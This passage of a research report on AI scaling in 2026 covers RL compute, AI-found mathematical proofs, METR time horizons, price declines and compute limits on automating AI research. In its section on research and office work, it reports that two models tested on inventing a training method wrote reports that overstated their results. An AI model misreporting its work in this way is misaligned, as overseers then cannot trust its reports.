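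With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that didn't show in its own results at 256 attempts. The combination's lead over the untrained model narrowly missed statistical significance.

Chess is a cleaner test because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. This may explain why accuracy on the first attempt rose steadily while success within 16 attempts barely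 changed for the larger models.

Cheng and colleagues also found that making more attempts during training led to more consistent success on easy problems and helped the model solve hard problems it had previously missed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes gains in both average performance and the best result from several attempts. Khatri and colleagues cite an experiment called ProRL, in which long training gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model solution strategies that its base model lacked.

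Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At 6,500 tokens per attempt and $12 per million tokens, the first success would cost about $78,000 on average, and someone would still have to recognise the correct answer. If RL raises the chance to one in ten, the average cost falls to less than a dollar. Yue and colleagues could still say that the base model already had the ability, even though nobody could have used it in practice.

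The evidence suggests that short training on moderately difficult problems mostly improves reliability, while longer training on hard problems, with many attempts at each, can bring out solutions that were previously too rare to be useful.

### How much compute should go to RL?

If RL only improved reliability, developers would have more reason to put extra compute into pre-training. Shen and colleagues compared 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. RL did little for a weak model, and further pre-training helped less once the model was well trained. But when the goal was to succeed at least once in 16 attempts, more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

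Better pre-training also made RL work better, in chess and in a mathematics model with a billion parameters. Cursor saw the same with a 30-billion-parameter coding model. It stopped the extra pre-training at three points and ran the same RL on each version. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned more reward.

The best share of compute for RL may grow with the total budget and then shrink, as a theoretical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts. The chess experiments may cover only the growth phase, since their largest pre-training runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, several million times less than Grok 4. Grading can also take a noticeable part of the budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts grading compute alongside model size, attempts and updates, because a model that judges intermediate steps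 gives more useful feedback than a pass or fail but needs its own compute.

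## Has scaling reached harder reasoning tasks?

In 2026 AI systems solved almost every problem in the hardest part of a leading mathematics benchmark and proved several famous conjectures. The best public models succeed about half the time at technical tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. They do much worse at inventing research methods, learning from experience and doing office work that needs judgement. More compute contributed to the gains, but methods, tools and data improved at the same time, and few published comparisons separate their effects.

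### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

FrontierMath is a mostly private set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. Mathematicians already know the answers, so a program can check what a model submits. When Epoch AI launched the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

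The first and last scores come from slightly different tests. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI revised the collection in June 2026, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public. Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The smaller set can't explain much of the rise, since removing five unsolved problems would have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score only from 38% to 42%.

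OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. If leaked answers had helped the model, it would have scored higher on the 28 than on the 20.

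### Problems that nobody had solved

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the result has a broad consequence: for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can even slightly beat the standard approximate methods, under the usual assumptions. Twelve days later OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

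The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of Lean code with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean's checker and four independently written ones accepted it within two days.

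Nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. A written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument himself.

### Ten thousand agents and one fluid

OpenAI has disclosed much more about its September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts smooth can reach unlimited speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it.

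The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. They had a new model in training and gave it all the open Millennium problems, along with some easier ones. The model ran as many agents at once, in groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

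One of the easier problems was the same question for a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Later, they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

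The winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. At the price of $12 per million tokens derived earlier for Kimi, that output would cost

$$130{,}000 \times \$12 \approx \$1.6\ \text{million}.$$

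OpenAI's model probably costs more to run than Kimi. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) mentions "millions of dollars", which is consistent with this.

This takes far less computation than training a model. Even if each token took a trillion operations, writing 130 billion tokens would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less than Grok 4's training run. Even if reading messages and documents multiplied the total several times, it would still be far smaller than that run. A company that already has a strong enough model can make many attempts like this one.

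The agents also built on human research. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on a closely related problem, insisted that the key ideas belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Their method depends on the outside force, which the official prize problem allows but some experts see as a loophole. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that by 20 November there was also an incomplete AI-assisted proof without the force.

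Other results needed very different amounts of computing and help:

| Result in 2026 | Output tokens | Agents | Time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better bound on zeros of the zeta function, August | 31 million | About 60 | Two sessions, one of a day and a half | Mostly encouragement from a non-mathematician |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 130 billion | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Choosing targets, moving agents, sharing ideas between groups |
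| Riemann hypothesis, November | Unknown | Unknown | At least six weeks | Guidance from an expert number theorist |

In the August work, Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. After a prompt to try again, it proved that at least 67.2% of zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%, according to Anthropic. At Kimi's price, the output would have cost about $370. Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof, and Alpöge's proof three months later used a different approach.

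The computing figures for the Riemann proof are missing, so it is unclear whether the hardest problem also needed the most computing. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the process. By contrast, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

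### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. The tasks mostly involve software. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time for tasks it completes successfully 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the longest horizon among models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

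The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That increase over 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported rate, but METR changed the tasks in between.

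The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a 27-hour horizon, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours.

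Multiplying a task's length by a given factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Part of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier to achieve than the same proportional growth would be now.

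A model with a 27-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every 27-hour job a company gives it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated to METR's scale, this time for an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a predicted ten hours would be 18 minutes. Naam criticises extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and the companies may define a task differently. But the gap is too large to ignore, and real work often has vague instructions and depends on things that only colleagues know.

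### Research and office work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a way of training AI as good as a better method people had recently developed. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Two of them had never seen the human method. Of these, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

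In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two less well-defined tasks, both research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, including writing and running the code, but fell short on the research itself, and the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

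The models do help people with research. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is a favourable test because a script's running time is easy to measure.

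Ordinary office work is a harder test in some ways. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. However, a pass mark at that level can hide progress below it, and one small research organisation isn't typical of most offices.

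Progress has been faster on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

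Epoch AI also tests whether models learn from experience, by having them play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. As of July 2026, it had seen little evidence that they improved (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A model's parameters don't change while it plays, so it can improve only by making good use of what it remembers or writes down from earlier games. Employees need to learn in a similar way from one project to the next, even if they have excellent technical skills.

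### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models fail once problems become hard enough. They tested models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

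The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy collapsed on harder ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, it fell to around zero by about ten discs. Near the point of collapse, the models also reasoned for less time, although they had tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models might face a basic barrier to general reasoning.

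Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the poor results were partly due to flaws in the tests. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Listing every move for the largest towers also took more text than the models could write. If each move takes 10 tokens, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, but the limit was about 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models succeeded with 15 discs.

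However, the length limit doesn't explain the earlier failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the tests and found that models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. On solvable river crossings, the models could handle more than 100 pairs of travellers.

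A better explanation is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 1,023 moves right in a row. Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got around this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split a 20-disc puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves, had a small model answer each one several times, and chose each move by vote. The resulting solution had no mistakes. The method needed a lot of computing and a person to divide up the task, but not a more capable model.

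The Apple paper was right that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of steps. Its broader suggestion of a barrier to reasoning now looks wrong, given what models proved in 2026. Written thinking does help models solve problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra does poorly on chess puzzles and sudoku when it has to answer without it.

### Is it difficulty, or the lack of a checker?

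How difficult people find a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for 167 years. It also reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, which its staff do as part of their normal work, the staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

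A checkable answer is a better guide, but it doesn't guarantee success:

| Task | Who or what checks it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program | 97.6% |
| Rebuilding whole programs from scratch | Automatic tests | 56% |
| Inventing a training method unseen | Training experiments | 15% of the human gain |
| Freelance projects | Human judges | 15.8% |
| Designing tests for METR | METR's staff | None useful |

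The 56% was the best score as of early July on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models work alone for weeks on programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. Newer models may do better. The work can be checked throughout but is very long, so difficulty still matters. The board game also has a score, and models didn't learn from it. An experiment can also measure precisely how good a new training method is.

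Progress on a task seems to depend on how much time and computing it takes to check a model's attempts. Lean can check one step of a proof with little computing, so thousands of agents can try ideas and throw away the bad ones. Each test of a training method requires training a model, which takes time and money, so even a large budget allows relatively few attempts. Reinforcement learning also needs many graded attempts, as discussed earlier, so slow checks limit training as well as the search for solutions.

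The freelance results suggest that ability carries over to work that only people can judge, but more slowly. METR's tests suggest the same. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found that it improved substantially over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### How much of the progress came from compute?

The rise in FrontierMath scores doesn't show whether scaling has reached harder reasoning tasks, because more than scale changed between July 2025 and September 2026. Developers changed the size and length of training, the training data, the methods, and the tools that models use during a test. Epoch AI also changed some of the problems.

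A few comparisons hold most of these things fixed. In OpenAI's early charts, described in the previous section, only the amount of training or thinking varied, and accuracy rose with both. GPT-5 Pro attempted FrontierMath Tier 4 twice. It solved 13% of the problems each time and 17% across both attempts, because the problems it solved only partly overlapped. Doubling the compute therefore added about 4 percentage points, provided something could pick out the right answers.

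The software that connects a model to a test can greatly change its score. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The 37-point gap comes from the software, with no change in training. Someone comparing two companies' scores could easily mistake that kind of gain for a better model. The Remote Labor Index has a similar problem, because the newer models tested on it also had better agent software.

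METR's pilot with the training script changed only the model and kept the task and the human time the same. It shows that the newer model, Fable 5, was more useful than Opus 4.6, but not why, since the two may differ in compute, data and methods.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days, falling to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He noted that much larger training runs and far more reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 110 days, yet the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Unless companies have kept much larger runs secret, bigger final runs are unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. More experiments, more reinforcement learning on top of existing models and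 longer thinking could account for a lot of it, and all of these use compute.

The companies' own explanations differ. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's usual trend, and DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is one of the few direct statements from a leading developer about what caused a particular gain, but it doesn't specify how much each factor contributed, and "organisational investment" could include better methods and data. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, also called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

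METR, by contrast, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary of its report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of it came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

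Google and Anthropic may be in different positions. The two explanations, better methods and more compute, also overlap because AI agents that do research run on chips. A company with more compute can run more of these agents, and progress from their ideas then looks like it came from better methods rather than more compute.

### Who underestimated the progress?

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies had the most to gain from high expectations, but their forecasts were the closest and only slightly too optimistic.

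Forecasters underestimated AI's progress by wide margins. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more in 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

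These forecasts probably exaggerate how much people underestimated AI in general. A forecasting question needs a clear result, so it often concerns a benchmark or a theorem, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks. Revenue is an important exception, since customers pay for work that no program can grade. Naam's comparison shows the opposite mistake of expecting too much by extending a benchmark trend to everyday work.

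In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts felt "much too conservative". By November METR's figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although it came from a harder set of tasks.

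## Can better methods make up for scarce inputs?

Better methods already greatly reduce the number of chips needed to build AI systems. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls to about a third each year. This hasn't reduced the demand for chips or electricity, because companies use the compute they save to train larger models and serve more people. Researchers disagree about whether methods would keep improving as fast if the supply of compute stopped growing.

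### Better methods and cheaper chips

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed for a fixed result, such as a given score on a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it as a better result from the same compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic progress from cheaper hardware, which gives a developer more operations per dollar but doesn't change how many the model needs.

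Suppose a training run costs $1 million. If better methods cut the compute it needs to a third in a year, the same result would cost about $330,000. If chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar, the recent rate given earlier, the cost would fall to about $220,000.

Suppose a company's compute grows threefold a year while the compute needed for any given result falls threefold. Its effective compute, the amount it would need to match its current results using the old methods, then grows ninefold a year. If the company stops getting more chips, that growth slows to threefold a year. Each equal gain in performance requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, so progress continues at half its former speed. Forethought, a research organisation, similarly assumes in a simulation that half of recent AI progress comes from more compute and half from better software.

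The example assumes that a shortage of chips doesn't slow the search for better methods. If the shortage cut the yearly saving from threefold to 1.7-fold, progress would run at a quarter of its original speed.

### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language model pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. The tenfold estimate is also Ho's, from 2026.

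Efficiency looks to be improving much faster when measured by how little compute it takes to catch up with earlier models. In an informal analysis from December 2025, the least training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging. Both averages are rough, because the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's output, and newer models may be better tuned to the tests. Reasoning models also need less training to reach a score because they do more computation at inference. The catch-up rate therefore probably overstates how fast the leaders are advancing, though it helps in estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's leaders.

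Estimates also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold saving in compute that the 2024 study reported over the whole period it covered. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested saved less than tenfold in total, and they estimate that others in the literature add less than another tenfold.

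Much of the remaining efficiency gains seems to appear only at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and to a better balance between model size and training text. But their test models had fewer than 30 million parameters, far smaller than the models they extrapolated to.

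If they are right, a company with a fixed supply of compute would lose some of the benefit of better methods as well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that developers expected more compute every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount.

Reasoning training was a large improvement of this kind. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. For Anthropic's models, the central estimate was a gain of around tenfold, with a range from no gain to 100-fold. About half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the model think for longer, so the saving in training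 compute was partly offset by greater use of compute at inference.

### Which techniques save which input?

| Technique | Mainly saves | What limits further savings |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse models | Arithmetic | Memory still has to hold every parameter |
| Compressed KV caches | Memory | The model loses information if they shrink too far |
| Lower precision | Memory and arithmetic | Going from 4 bits to 1 would save at most fourfold |
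| Distillation | Training compute | Needs a stronger model to imitate |
| Keeping processors busy | Chip time | At most 2.9-fold if training now reaches 35% of rated speed |
| Better cooling and power supply | Electricity | At most 29% of a typical AI site's peak power |

A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, divides its layers into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6, described earlier, uses about 3% of its parameters at a time. A model that used all trillion parameters would perform better, so the efficiency gain is less than 30-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on other published work, that sparse models need about half as much training compute for the same performance. Sparse models help less when memory is the scarce input, as it was in 2026.

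Compressing the KV cache saves memory directly. Kimi stores 512 numbers per token in each layer. If each of its 64 attention heads kept its own key and value of 128 numbers each, it would have to store

$$64 \times 2 \times 128 = 16{,}384\ \text{numbers},$$

or 32 times as many. The 4-gigabyte cache for a 128,000-token text would then take up 128 gigabytes.

DeepSeek used sparse layers and compressed caches in its V3 model and trained it to predict several tokens at once. Epoch AI reports that V3 needed about a tenth as much training compute as Meta's Llama 3.

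Developers can calculate the limits of what lower precision, fuller use of processors and better cooling can save, and none of them could deliver another tenfold saving. New designs and training methods have no known limit, but an improvement to one part of training may not help much overall. If half of a run's compute goes on a step that nobody can improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency.

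Methods that save one input often use more of another. For example, repeating or rewriting text stretches a limited supply of data but takes more compute.

### How fast is the price falling?

Better methods, cheaper chips and competition all lower the price that customers pay. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

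The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter when the score is new and by 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes one such case, in which reasoning models at first cost up to 83 times as much per token as ordinary ones. That premium disappeared within two quarters, largely because of competition from DeepSeek's R1.

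In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. But a price cut that comes out of a company's profits doesn't save chips or electricity. To reduce the effect of changing profit margins, they then looked only at open models, and they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the remaining decline was about threefold a year, close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training.

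The 13-fold figure also applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that, after adjusting for quality, list prices per token across the whole market fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. New models were better but sold at similar prices, while the prices of existing models barely moved. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had too little data on tokens per task to rule one out.

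Customers can also save by choosing smaller models. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September. The leading models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September, so switching probably explains part of the drop in price.

### Why hasn't this reduced demand for chips?

Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts and checking one with AI costs $5. It might check only the 500 most important, for $2,500. If the price fell to 50 cents, it might check them all, for $5,000. Spending would double because use rose twentyfold while the price fell only tenfold. If the electricity needed for each check also fell tenfold, the company's electricity use would double too, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

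Lower prices don't always have this effect. If the company had only 2,500 contracts, checking them all at the new price would cost $1,250, half what it spent before. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, argues that there is still plenty of work for AI to take on as prices fall, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic.

So far, growth in use has more than cancelled out the savings. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020, because developers used better methods and chips to train much larger models. Agents and reasoning models also use far more tokens for each task. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth came from more capable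 models as well as lower prices.

The shortage of compute makes the effect stronger. While AI companies are limiting how much people can use their models, a method that halves the compute for each answer lets them give twice as many answers with the same chips. It gives them no reason to buy fewer chips until they run out of customers or profitable uses.

### Would a shortage of compute slow the search for better methods?

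If AI systems could do AI research on their own, a company could have the equivalent of many more researchers without hiring anyone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress might then speed up even with a fixed supply of chips. Automated researchers would find better methods and use them to build better automated researchers, perhaps quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. As covered earlier, AI systems are still much worse at inventing training methods than at running experiments.

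Epoch AI objects that ideas need testing. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, it argues that the acceleration from automating AI research could last only until compute for experiments became the bottleneck. Automated researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

Better researchers might need less compute, because they could choose their experiments more carefully or run them on small models. If tests at a thousandth of full size gave reliable answers, researchers could run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-size experiment. The transformer results above offer some evidence both for and against this idea. The largest gains appeared only at large scale, which suggests that a company without much compute couldn't benefit from them. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the pattern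 by comparing very small models, so finding such a method may take much less compute than using it.

The disagreement is largely about how well researchers and compute can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At zero, the two work like eggs and flour in a fixed recipe, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Between zero and one, extra researchers help, but only up to a ceiling. At one or above, there is no ceiling. A common formula for the total research effort is

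$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is research labour, human or automated, both measured relative to today. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is a simplification. The table shows what happens if compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
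|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

The 0.7 figure is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it as a rough guide because it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much more compute the companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. One version of the calculation gave 2.58, and the other gave −0.10, which is effectively zero.

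The first version counts raw compute as the input, and the second counts experiments. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and companies give each researcher 100 times as much of it. In the first version, this is a strong response to a lower price, and the elasticity is 2. But suppose the leading models have also become 100 times larger. A full-size experiment now costs ten times as much as before, and each researcher still runs the same number of them. In the second version, the same behavior gives an elasticity of zero, because companies didn't replace any experiments with staff even when experiments became more expensive.

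Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their staff numbers include people who don't do research. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, so the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Both also worked on the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who call the earlier findings inconclusive. They don't offer a new elasticity, but they calculate that research productivity has to rise by about 15% for each point AI gains on Epoch AI's index of overall capability if progress is to keep accelerating without more compute or staff.

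Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive by spring 2026. The index had risen 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI had given them no benefit at the start, the gain per point was

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the result would be about 4%. Both results are below the threshold, so AI was probably speeding up research, but not enough to sustain an acceleration on its own. But these are averages over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

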